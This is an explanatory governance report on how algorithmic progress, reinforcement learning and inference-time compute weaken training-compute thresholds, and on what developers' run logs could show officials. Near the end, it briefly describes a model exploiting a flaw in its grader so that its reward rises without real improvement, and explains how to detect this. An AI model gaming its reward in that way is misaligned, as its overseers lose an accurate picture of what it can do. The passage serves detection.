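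### How a fixed threshold ages

A law that sets a threshold in physical operations takes no account of $e$. If efficiency improves by a factor $r$ each year, an ability that once took $C_0$ operations takes

$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{r^t}$$

after $t$ years. For an ability that took $10^{26}$ FLOP at the start:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
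| 2.1-fold | $4.8 \times 10^{25}$ | $2.3 \times 10^{25}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ |
| 3-fold | $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ | $3.7 \times 10^{24}$ |
| 6-fold | $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ | $2.8 \times 10^{24}$ | $4.6 \times 10^{23}$ |

If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a capability that took $10^{26}$ FLOP to train takes about $10^{25}$ two years later. Executive Order 14110 set its $10^{26}$ threshold in October 2023. By December 2026, at the same rate, a run of about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP would match a $10^{26}$ FLOP run using 2023 methods. At the sixfold rate, $4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP would be enough, which is less than Gopher's training used in 2021.

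The comparison is partly hypothetical because no publicly known model had reached $10^{26}$ FLOP in 2023. But it matters for any rule that uses compute as a proxy for a fixed level of danger. A rule that only aims to find the few largest projects of the day becomes outdated in a different way, because the leading developers have also been increasing their compute.

### Measuring the gain

Nobody can observe $e$ directly, so researchers choose a fixed result and estimate how much less compute newer methods need to reach it. The estimate depends heavily on which result they choose.

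Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues chose the prediction of ordinary text. They collected published perplexity scores on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an old collection of mostly newspaper text, and ran some evaluations themselves. About 231 models from 2012 to 2023 had enough information for the analysis. They then added the passage of time to the Chinchilla formula, so that each parameter and each training token counts for more in later years:

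$$N_{\text{eff}} = N\,e^{g_N (Y - Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D\,e^{g_D (Y - Y_0)}$$

Here $Y$ is the year of the model, $Y_0$ is the reference year, $g_N$ and $g_D$ are yearly growth rates, and $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, not the efficiency factor. Training compute is about $6ND$, so effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates. If better methods double the value of both a parameter and a token every 16.8 months, effective compute doubles every 8.4 months.

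Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that algorithmic efficiency grows about 2.7-fold a year. The 95% interval runs from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year, which corresponds to doubling times of about 14 to 5 months. They found that growth in compute contributed more to better scores over the period than better algorithms did. Their estimate leaves out post-training and other improvements to models that have finished pre-training, such as better prompting, so an official who uses the 2.7-fold rate has to add those gains separately.

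The December 2025 paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index used average benchmark scores instead, and put the gain from better methods at about sixfold a year. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Ho and colleagues found in that paper that the best models' ability rose by 0.55 units a year on its own scale, or about 13 points on the published one. Within a single Llama generation, ten times the compute added about 9 points, so a 13-point rise is worth about 28 times the compute. The compute of notable models grew about fourfold a year, which leaves a factor of about seven for better methods. Across the three Llama generations, the gain from ten times the compute ranged from about 7 to 11 points, which would put the factor anywhere between 4 and 18.

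Benchmark scores come from finished models, and the paper's ranking includes reasoning models such as GPT-5 and o3 at high settings. The sixfold figure therefore includes at least some of the gains from post-training, and probably some of the effect of long reasoning. An official who applies this rate and then adds a full allowance for reinforcement learning would count some of the same progress twice.

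### Where the gains come from

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study estimated for 2012 to 2023. They took a small modern transformer, replaced its parts one at a time with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Multiplied together, the separate gains implied a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, the kind of network most language models used before the transformer. But when they combined the changes in one model, the improvement was only 7.9-fold, because the gains overlapped.

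Adding estimates from other papers for better data, tokenisers and mixture-of-experts designs brought the total to about 76-fold, still far short of 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes and found that the transformers' advantage grew with model size. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. They extended the curves to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, a typical size for a notable model in 2023, and estimated that switching to transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352 at that scale. The Chinchilla correction contributed a further factor of 3.7 and the smaller changes a factor of 2.6, for a total of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

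The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the factor of 352 is a long extrapolation that depends heavily on the fitted slope for LSTMs. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning and covers no innovations after 2023.

The switch to transformers and the Chinchilla correction make up 88% of the estimated progress on a logarithmic scale. Both are already built into the Chinchilla formula, so an official who starts from that formula can't count them again. Even a reliable average rate of progress for 2012 to 2023 therefore wouldn't show how much training recipes have improved since 2022.

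Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one openly published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models with combinations of the two, using up to $10^{19}$ FLOP. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss on a single text, which would have favoured models trained on similar text. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

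This suggests that much of $e$ can come from the quality of the training data, which a compute report doesn't show if it gives only the number of tokens. Two runs with identical compute, parameters and token counts could differ several-fold in effective compute because one developer filtered its text better. But $10^{19}$ FLOP is a ten-millionth of $10^{26}$, and the balance between data and model design may be different in large runs. Public recipes also leave out what the leading companies have kept secret.

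| Study | What newer methods have to match | Yearly gain | Are post-training gains inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Prediction of Wikipedia and newspaper text | 2.7-fold | No |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Average score on many benchmarks | About 6-fold | At least partly |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss on web text, extrapolated to 2023-sized runs | 2.1-fold | No |
| Patel and Han | Average score on ten easy benchmarks after small pre-training runs | About 1.9-fold | No |

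The estimates differ less than they appear to, because the highest one includes kinds of progress that the others exclude. They also cover different years. None of them measures progress in a particular dangerous skill, which could be much faster if a developer concentrates on it.

### Gains that grow with the size of the run

If some improvements work better in large runs, $e$ depends on $C$ as well as on the year. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts design might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary model at $10^{20}$ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at $10^{25}$. A small laboratory that copied the design at the lower scale would gain little, while a leading company using it at the higher scale would gain as much as if it had four times the compute.

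Smaller developers may therefore catch up with earlier leading models more slowly than the ageing table implies, since part of the gain disappears when they use less compute. The oldest large model is also a poor baseline, because a high rate of improvement over it doesn't guarantee progress over last year's model. Gundlach and colleagues compared a series of growing mixture-of-experts models with LSTMs and found an apparent gain of 63% a year. Compared with ordinary transformers, the same models were better by a constant factor of two, so the yearly gain was zero.

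Davidson thinks this problem is small in practice, because companies probably measure their progress every few months against recent models. He wants them to publish such data, and an official could also ask for it. If a developer found that its new recipe needs $10^{24}$ FLOP to match what last year's recipe did with $4 \times 10^{24}$, $e$ grew fourfold in a year at about that scale. One such comparison would be more useful than an industry average, especially if the developer repeated it at two or three sizes to show whether the gain rises with scale.

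### Wider access and stronger leaders

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of ability. The performance effect is that a developer with a fixed budget can reach a higher level. Under the threefold rate, a company that could afford only $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP could after two years match the earlier results of a rival that had used $10^{26}$. The rival, still using $10^{26}$, would by then have the equivalent of $9 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP at the earlier efficiency.

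Leading developers usually reach a new and dangerous ability first, and others follow as it gets cheaper. How long that takes depends on hardware prices as well as algorithms. A CNAS report on AI trends projected that the cost of training a model of any given ability would fall about a thousandfold within five years. If algorithms improved threefold each year, they would account for a factor of 243, and cheaper computing would account for the remaining factor of about 4. At that rate, a model that costs \$100 million to train could be matched five years later for about \$100,000.

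Reports on the leaders' models are therefore useful to officials even when those models are well guarded. If tests on a leading model reveal a serious hacking ability, governments have some time to prepare before many others have it. At the rates in the ageing table, the compute needed for the same ability falls to a tenth in 15 months to about three years. The delay could be much shorter if somebody steals the model or learns how it was trained.

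As training compute grows, more models exceed a fixed threshold, while better algorithms let models below it match the capabilities of older models above it. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed $10^{25}$ FLOP by the end of 2028. A regulator that at first received a handful of notifications could then receive many, mostly for unremarkable models, and still miss some capable ones. *Training Compute Thresholds* therefore advises regulators to update the thresholds as the technology changes.

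### Anthropic's disclosure

The strongest evidence that the link has loosened came on December 4, 2026, when Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train. He added that public estimates had typically been too high, and credited algorithmic progress with most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he also argued that training compute is no longer enough to indicate what a model can do.

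Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, made the same points that day and added that some models had used clearly less than $10^{26}$. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that McCandlish thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though Anthropic cannot see their figures. The company has recommended a threshold of $10^{25}$ since June, and McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most developers. He acknowledged that publishing the information puts the company at a competitive disadvantage.

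In October 2023, a model trained with less than $10^{26}$ FLOP could be as large as any publicly known model. Three years later, one of the leading developers was advancing the frontier with models below the same threshold. An official who knew only that these models fell below it could not have told them from much weaker ones.

The disclosure is much less useful for measuring $e$. Anthropic didn't name the models below the threshold or give a compute figure for any particular model. It didn't publish their parameter counts, their data volumes, or the share of each model's compute that went to reinforcement learning. Since the claim applies only to "most" models, the strongest may have used more compute. It also covers only released models, so it gives no information about the compute used for models that Anthropic was keeping for its own use.

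A low total can also have causes other than better pre-training. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI chose to expand post-training, which gave better returns, but could not yet do so on the scale of GPT-4.5's pre-training. A company that changes what it uses compute for can get a stronger model with less of it, even if its pre-training is no more efficient.

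Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models from public information, replied to backslashN on LessWrong. He had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, based partly on the prices that customers paid and the profit margins that those prices implied. He had assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each one. The usual formula gives

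$$6 \times (6.5 \times 10^{11}) \times (7.8 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.0 \times 10^{26}$$

After the disclosure he suggested 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per active parameter, which gives about $7 \times 10^{25}$. He also now thinks it more likely that Anthropic trained on 16-bit numbers than on 8-bit ones, and that its chips run further below their peak when serving customers.

Nesov's old guess was plausible but about four times too high, even though he was estimating models on sale and had their prices and speeds. Outsiders have neither for an unreleased model, so their estimates of its compute are likely to be worse unless the developer reports a figure.

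Nesov thinks the statement is consistent with Anthropic's larger models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than $10^{26}$ operations, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. If he is right, part of Fable 5.1's high index score comes from a larger training run, and the old trend line is less wrong than it would be if the model had used less than $10^{26}$.

Commenters also discussed international agreements that would rely on counting compute. backslashN called the disclosure very bad news for them, because a small, unmonitored cluster might be enough to train a dangerous model. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than the designers of such agreements had assumed. Nesov answered that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. If Fable 5.0 took $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP and the newest methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take $10^{26}$.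 That is a big run for a secret project, but the compute needed would fall with each further improvement.

### Compute sets the pace of algorithm research

Anthropic's statement is about the compute in each training run, but the company uses much more compute in total. If an H100-hour costs \$2, a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP costs about \$160 million, under 2% of the nearly \$10 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Much of the rest goes to serving customers, but some goes to experiments that make the next run more efficient. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research.

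Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, builds an argument on this. Researchers come up with ideas and write code, and compute is needed to find out which ideas work. One simple model, which he takes from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, is

$$\text{speed of software progress} \propto L^{0.55} K^{0.45}$$

where $L$ is research labour by people and AI, and $K$ is compute for research. Doubling the labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, but doubling the compute as well makes it twice as fast. Even ten times the labour gives only a 3.5-fold speed-up if the compute stays the same.

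According to Tadepalli, METR estimated that AI itself caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. He objects that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute. Once he allows for that extra compute, AI's share falls below half. He says this result doesn't depend on the exact equation. METR warned in its report that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, so both estimates are uncertain.

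Josh You of Epoch AI found that Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year. If its research compute grew equally fast, the equation implies that progress would become almost 1.9 times as fast each year, even with no additional labour. The speedup may be smaller, because a growing share of the spending could be going to serving customers.

The essay *My picture of the present in AI* also treats compute for experiments as an input to algorithmic progress. It estimates that AI tools made engineers at an AI company about 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is only part of the labour and labour is only one input. The essay attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of AI progress to algorithms. For 2012 to 2023, the 2024 study's estimates imply a share of about 40%, though its measure excludes post-training.

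Gundlach and colleagues give another reason why compute limits the search for better algorithms. A method that works best at large scale can look useless in a small experiment, so researchers may need big runs to discover it. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute from energy, chip supply or regulation could substantially slow algorithmic progress. McCandlish expects algorithmic progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs hardly grow. Both could be true of a company with plenty of research compute. Tadepalli concludes that rules limiting research compute would work better than the METR estimate suggests.

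If a developer reports $8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP two years in a row while its research compute quadruples, an official reading the reports has good reason to expect the second model to be stronger.

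## How post-training and computation at use raise ability

Developers now use much of their compute on a model after pre-training ends. An official who estimates loss from compute, and then ability from loss, leaves out whatever that work adds, and also the gains from tools and from letting the finished model work for longer.

### How a model learns to reason

A pre-trained model has learned to continue text, and it gets most hard maths problems wrong. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) explains in detail how reinforcement learning changes this. The Chinese company DeepSeek took its pre-trained model DeepSeek-V3 and turned it into a reasoning model, R1-Zero, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. Each training step went as follows:

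1. The model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, such as maths problems and coding exercises, whose answers a computer could check.
2. A program compared the maths answers with the known solutions and ran the code against prepared tests. Correct attempts earned a reward, and so did attempts that followed the required layout.
3. The training algorithm compared each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the other rewards for the same question:

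$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

4. The algorithm adjusted the model's parameters to make attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. A limit kept any one step from changing the model too much.

Suppose four of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 attempts are wrong, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. This is one reason reasoning training needs a pre-trained model strong enough to succeed at least sometimes.

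The answers grew steadily longer over the 10,400 steps, although nothing in the reward favoured length. Attempts in which the model checked its work or tried a second approach were presumably right more often, so training made that behaviour more common. At one point the model suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often while reconsidering its reasoning. After step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, and both answer length and scores jumped.

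During reinforcement learning, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Epoch AI reports a rise from 10% to 71% by about step 8,000 of the same training, and estimates that reinforcement learning used a fifth as much compute as pre-training. That estimate looks much too high. Even if every attempt had reached the maximum length, the model would have generated about 210 billion tokens, while DeepSeek-V3 was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion. At 8 FLOP per active parameter for each reinforcement learning token and 6 for each pre-training token, reinforcement learning used at most about 2% as much compute as pre-training.

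Epoch AI's other example from 2025 compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o1 at a high setting. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, although Epoch AI is not certain that o1 started from GPT-4o. Another 10% of pre-training compute would have added only about 0.4 index points, at the rate of 9 points per tenfold increase that Ho and colleagues found for the Llama models.

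These results are from the first generation of reasoning models, and OpenAI kept improving its models in the same way. Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base, so that post-training alone produced 18 months of gains. If they are right, OpenAI's pre-training compute did not reflect the rise of about 7 index points from o1 to GPT-5.

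The best models improved faster once reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI finds that the best index score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Some of that gap may come from developers putting their best work into reasoning models. But o1-mini, a small reasoning model from September 2024, scored 137, the same as the much larger GPT-4.5 five months later.

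### How much compute reinforcement learning takes

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimates in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that training the first reasoning models took only about 1.01 times as much compute as training their base models. A developer could therefore do ten times as much reinforcement learning and add only about a tenth to the total. Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, reinforcement learning that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match a fixed amount of pre-training in six to ten months. After that, it could hardly grow faster than the developer's whole compute budget.

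The leading developers don't publish how they split computation for their current models, and the available figures measure different things. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports measurements from an open development pipeline, in which reinforcement learning took about 1.4 million GPU-hours, or 17% of the total. For the pipeline's reasoning models, most of the reinforcement learning hours went to generating attempts.

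The share can be far higher for a company that starts from somebody else's model. Cursor, which makes coding software, built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot. Cursor's Lee Robinson said that only a quarter of the final model's compute went into the base model, according to TBPN Digest's *Cursor's Composer 2 is built on Kimi K2 with RL fine-tuning* (2026). The rest included both reinforcement learning and further pre-training on code-heavy text, which improved the results of the reinforcement learning that followed, according to Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2*. The next version started from the same Kimi checkpoint and improved through more training on harder tasks, according to Cursor's *Composer 2.5*.

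*Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pre-training fell from 67% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while post-training rose from 5% to 55%. These shares cover all the compute the two companies use, probably including many experiments, so they do not show how compute is split for any single model. But post-training's share is now almost eight times that of pre-training, so reinforcement learning probably takes a large part of the total compute for many of their models.

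What a report implies about a model's ability depends heavily on how the developer split the compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer reports $10^{26}$ FLOP. If reinforcement learning took 17%, pre-training got $8.3 \times 10^{25}$. If the split was 55 to 7 in favor of reinforcement learning, pre-training got only $1.1 \times 10^{25}$, and at the Llama rate the pre-trained model would be about 8 index points weaker. The official would also have to add the gain from reinforcement learning, for which nobody has published a comparable rate that holds across developers.

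Reinforcement learning now takes a lot of compute, partly because the practice tasks have become long. Lambert shows figures from Microsoft AI, where a typical attempt at a maths or science problem took 7 minutes. A typical software engineering attempt took 93 minutes and 249 turns, in each of which the model acts and then sees the result. Developers also use compute to run language models that grade work a simple program cannot check, and to monitor the models' reasoning. OpenAI put the monitoring overhead at about 20% of the inference compute it monitored after the Hugging Face incident.

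Additional computation is sometimes better used for pre-training than for reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes an experiment that gave very small models fixed computation budgets and varied the share used for reinforcement learning. With small budgets, the best split put nearly all the computation into pre-training. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew.

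For the larger models in that experiment, more reinforcement learning hardly changed the chance that at least one of 16 attempts was right, and sometimes lowered it slightly. That would fit the idea that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model do more reliably what it could already do occasionally. If so, an evaluator could learn a lot about a model's future abilities by running the pre-trained version many times. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* partly disagrees, arguing that reinforcement learning also lets a model do tasks it could not do before with any amount of computation at use. Models with 20 million parameters are weak evidence about systems many thousands of times larger, so an official should not count on repeated runs of the pre-trained version to reveal those future abilities.

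### Cheap improvements after training

Some improvements need almost no training compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared many of them by asking how much extra pre-training would have had the same effect. They call the result the compute-equivalent gain:

1. Measure the score $p$ of a model trained with compute $C$, without the improvement.
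2. Measure the score $p^*$ of the same model with the improvement.
3. Estimate the compute $C'$ that an unimproved model would need to reach $p^*$.
4. Divide $C'$ by $C$.

Toolformer, for example, is a 6.7-billion-parameter model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. Training its base model took about $1.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. Toolformer beat GPT-3, which took about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to train, on tests of facts, maths and dates, so the gain on those tests is equivalent to at least a 20-fold increase in training compute. Teaching it to use the tools took about $10^{19}$ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute used to train the base model.

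| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates, none on translation | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to think step by step | About 9 on some maths and common-sense tests | None | Up to 10 times |
| Having a second model pick the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on maths problems | About 0.05% | About 200 times |
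| An agent program that plans, tests and retries (LATS) | Over 10 on coding | None | About 80 times |
| Further training on carefully cleaned science text | About 5 on science, over 67 on maths | About 10% | Unchanged |
| Training to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many language tests | About 0.3% | Unchanged |

Most of the improvements studied had a gain above 5, and many had one above 20. Extra training typically took less than 1% of the original compute. With a gain of 5 on a task, a model trained with $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP would do as well on that task as an unimproved model trained with $10^{26}$ FLOP.

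The phrase "on the task in question" matters because a calculator doesn't help a model write better legal advice, while more pre-training tends to help with most things. Davidson and colleagues used published scores rather than running experiments. Often they found only that a small improved model had beaten a bigger unimproved one, and they reported the gap between the two as a minimum. They had little confidence in any single estimate, and their check with newer models found smaller gains from step-by-step thinking. Those gains have probably shrunk further, because reasoning models now think step by step without being asked.

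The method gives no number in the most worrying cases. Researchers connected GPT-4 to the web, chemical documentation and laboratory robots, and the resulting system planned and carried out chemical syntheses. No amount of training compute would let a language model do any of that on its own, so there is no $C'$ to estimate. It is also not known how gains add up when a developer combines several improvements, though some combinations clearly work. Cleaned data plus a majority vote over many answers gave a gain above 2,000 on two maths tests, compared with 67 for the cleaned data alone.

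These improvements are cheap, so many people can make them once they have access to a model. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers keep a "safety buffer" by introducing protective measures while a model's measured ability is still some way below the dangerous level. The people most likely to find improvements to an unreleased model are the developer's own staff, who can connect it to internal tools and code.

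### How token budgets change a score

Computation at use produced much of the gain that people credit to reinforcement learning. Ord points out in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that the first reasoning models wrote about 30 times as much text per problem as their base models, and that this longer reasoning raised their scores far more than the training did directly. The training mainly enabled the models to use the extra length. The terms for post-training and use in the formula at the start therefore overlap, and an official who estimates them separately can count the same gain twice.

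Evaluators therefore have to decide how much computation to allow. They usually set a token budget, the maximum number of tokens an AI agent may process before the test ends. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran the same tasks at many different budgets. One task, "The Last Ones", was a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks, that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no tested model completed the range with a budget under 30 million tokens. Under the 2.5 million token cap that AISI had used for an earlier series of hacking tests, every model would have failed.

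AISI found similar effects on shorter tasks. Models needed a budget of at least 10 million tokens to solve around 8% of its narrower hacking tasks, and some tasks took up to 50 million. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million improved results on two software benchmarks by about 25%. The cause seems to be that models need more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer. A task that takes a person a minute takes a model thousands of tokens, an hour's work takes millions, and a week's work can take billions. A fixed budget therefore rules out the longest tasks first, including many of the ones that worry governments.

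AISI compares models by estimating the length of hacking task, measured in human working time, that each completes 80% of the time. For the strongest models, that length rose from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones, and the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. A regulator that always tested with the small budget would therefore have underestimated both the models' ability and how fast it was improving.

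More tokens do not help on every task. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI thinks extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing whether an attack succeeded. Unfortunately, hacking is one of the best examples. Tools matter because they let the agent do this checking. Epoch AI found that o3 scored significantly higher with tools than without them, using the same trained model.

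Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 stopped improving when compute per task reached about the most they had used in training, so a model trained with up to 100,000 tokens of reasoning gained nothing from a million. He thinks that within the past year developers have begun to train models that keep improving far past that point, at least in some fields. He calls this compute extrapolation, and suggests describing it by how far past the training maximum scores keep rising, and how steeply.

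Developers don't publish how many tokens their models used per task in training, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a model stops improving at that budget or keeps improving beyond it. If it stops, a test at that budget finds its full ability, but otherwise an evaluator may have to pay for very large runs and still not know how much further the model could improve.

### Ord's argument about compute rules

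Compute thresholds assume that a model's ability is mostly settled by the time its training ends. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that computation at use breaks this assumption. He starts from studies in which ten times the computation on a task often improved results as much as three to ten times the pre-training compute. From these he takes a rule of thumb:

$$\log_{10} C_{\text{equivalent}} = \log_{10} C_{\text{pre-training}} + 0.7 \times \log_{10} M$$

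Here $M$ is how many times more computation the model uses on each task. A model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual computation gets $24 + 0.7 \times 4 = 26.8$, so it performs about as well as a model trained with nearly $10^{27}$ FLOP. Its actual training compute is below both the European and the American thresholds. Across the full range in the studies, the equivalent training compute is anywhere between $10^{26}$ and $10^{28}$ FLOP.

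Ord presents the rule as a rough guide. He says its main weakness is that many methods level off, and a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the computation might not be able to use most of it. He thought this limit would not last, since OpenAI had shown o3 using 10,000 times as much computation as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. Tillman's account of the newest models suggests that Ord was right, but only in some fields.

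Legislators could add computation at use to the threshold. Ord sees a serious problem with this, because the law would then cover how people use a model as well as the model itself, and the same model could fall inside the rules one day and outside them the next. He considers a lower threshold, perhaps $10^{24}$ FLOP, for models with post-training that lets them benefit from long reasoning. That would be easier to apply but still less clear than a single number. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI while it is running, finds the literature moving towards keeping training thresholds as an initial screen and adding separate rules for use.

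The same argument is also partly reassuring. If a model needs 100 times the computation for each task, a developer with a given number of chips can run only a hundredth as many copies, so a powerful new model changes less on its first day. Stolen weights are worth less to a thief who has to pay for that computation. But Epoch AI pointed out in its reply to Ord that the cost of reaching a given level of ability has been falling quickly, which makes this somewhat less reassuring.

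### What a developer can do with an unreleased model

An unreleased model may be considerably stronger in its developer's hands than outsiders would guess, and it can become stronger without further training. The computation used to run it on a task is small next to a training run. If a model has 500 billion active parameters and uses 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, a billion-token attempt at one task takes about $10^{21}$ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of a $10^{26}$ FLOP training run. AISI mentions a recent model that used up to a billion tokens on one of Epoch AI's software tests and made progress on rebuilding a program, a task that would have taken a human engineer weeks.

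Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A company with that many could make about 150 such attempts a day, each a billion tokens long, by running 1% of them at a tenth of their peak speed. Outside evaluators can rarely afford this, and they don't have the chance to try it on an unreleased model. Tests of the company's last public model are a poor substitute, because newer models tend to gain more from large token budgets.

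A developer can also use a model running with a lot of computation to train one that needs less. Ord describes how DeepMind did this with its Go program AlphaGo Zero. A network that suggested moves played much better when combined with a search through thousands of possible continuations than it did alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves that the search had chosen, and repeated the cycle with the improved network. A language model could in principle go through the same cycle, with long reasoning in place of the search. Each round would give the next model, at a low token budget, ability that the previous model had only at a high one, while the first model's training report stayed the same.

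An official can't repeat such experiments but can ask for the results. The most useful would be the model's scores on dangerous tasks at several token budgets, with the tools that the company's own staff use, and the largest token budget per task in training. Comparing the two would show how far the tests went beyond the training budget. If the scores were still rising at the largest budget tested, they are only a minimum estimate of the model's ability.

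## What loss curves and run logs add

With a developer's run log, an official could look up a model's loss instead of forecasting it from compute, and would not have to guess how efficient the training recipe was.

### What a run log contains

The loss curve plots loss against training steps, usually with one line for the training text and another for held-out text. If the training line keeps falling while the held-out line levels off, the model is memorising its data, and an official should expect less from it than its compute suggests. Loss typically drops further near the end of a run, when the developer lowers the learning rate, so an official who treats the loss at 80% of the run as final will underestimate the model. Early readings still help with forecasting, as they did on Marin's mixture-of-experts run.

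Checkpoint tests are probably the most useful part of the log, because they connect the loss to particular skills. If a developer regularly tests checkpoints on hacking tasks, an official can see how far the loss had fallen when the model began to succeed at them.

Developers test checkpoints throughout reinforcement learning. Microsoft AI (2026) published curves of these test scores for its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, showing first-attempt success rates on a mathematics contest, hard coding problems and software repairs. The company says it designed the training for "log-linear climbs" over many thousands of steps, in which each doubling of the steps adds about the same number of points. If a score rises 5 points between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and another 5 by step 4,000, an official can expect roughly 5 more by step 8,000, unless the score is already close to 100%. A curve that was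 still climbing when the developer stopped would suggest that more of the same training could improve the model.

A reward curve shows the average reward a model earns per attempt. It is easier to misread than a test curve because the reward can rise when the model gets better at the task or when it exploits a flaw in the grading. If the reward climbs while scores on separate tests stay flat, an exploit is the more likely cause. The list of practice tasks is also useful. If it included thousands of exercises in breaking into networks, an official would learn more about the model's hacking ability from it than from any compute total.

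Large runs also stop and restart, because chips fail or the loss suddenly jumps. Engineers then resume from a saved checkpoint, sometimes with different settings, and discard the steps that came after it. Those steps use compute without improving the model. If a developer repeats 8% of its steps, a compute total based on hardware will be about 8% higher than one based on tokens, and the log will show the restarts that caused the gap. The log can also reveal a related model that has no report of its own, if engineers started a second run from one of the checkpoints.

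Records of hardware use give the number of chips, their running time and utilisation, which an official needs to check the compute total. If the entries are labelled by training stage, they also show how the developer split compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning. But a run log ends when training does, so it doesn't cover tools or larger token budgets that the developer adds later.

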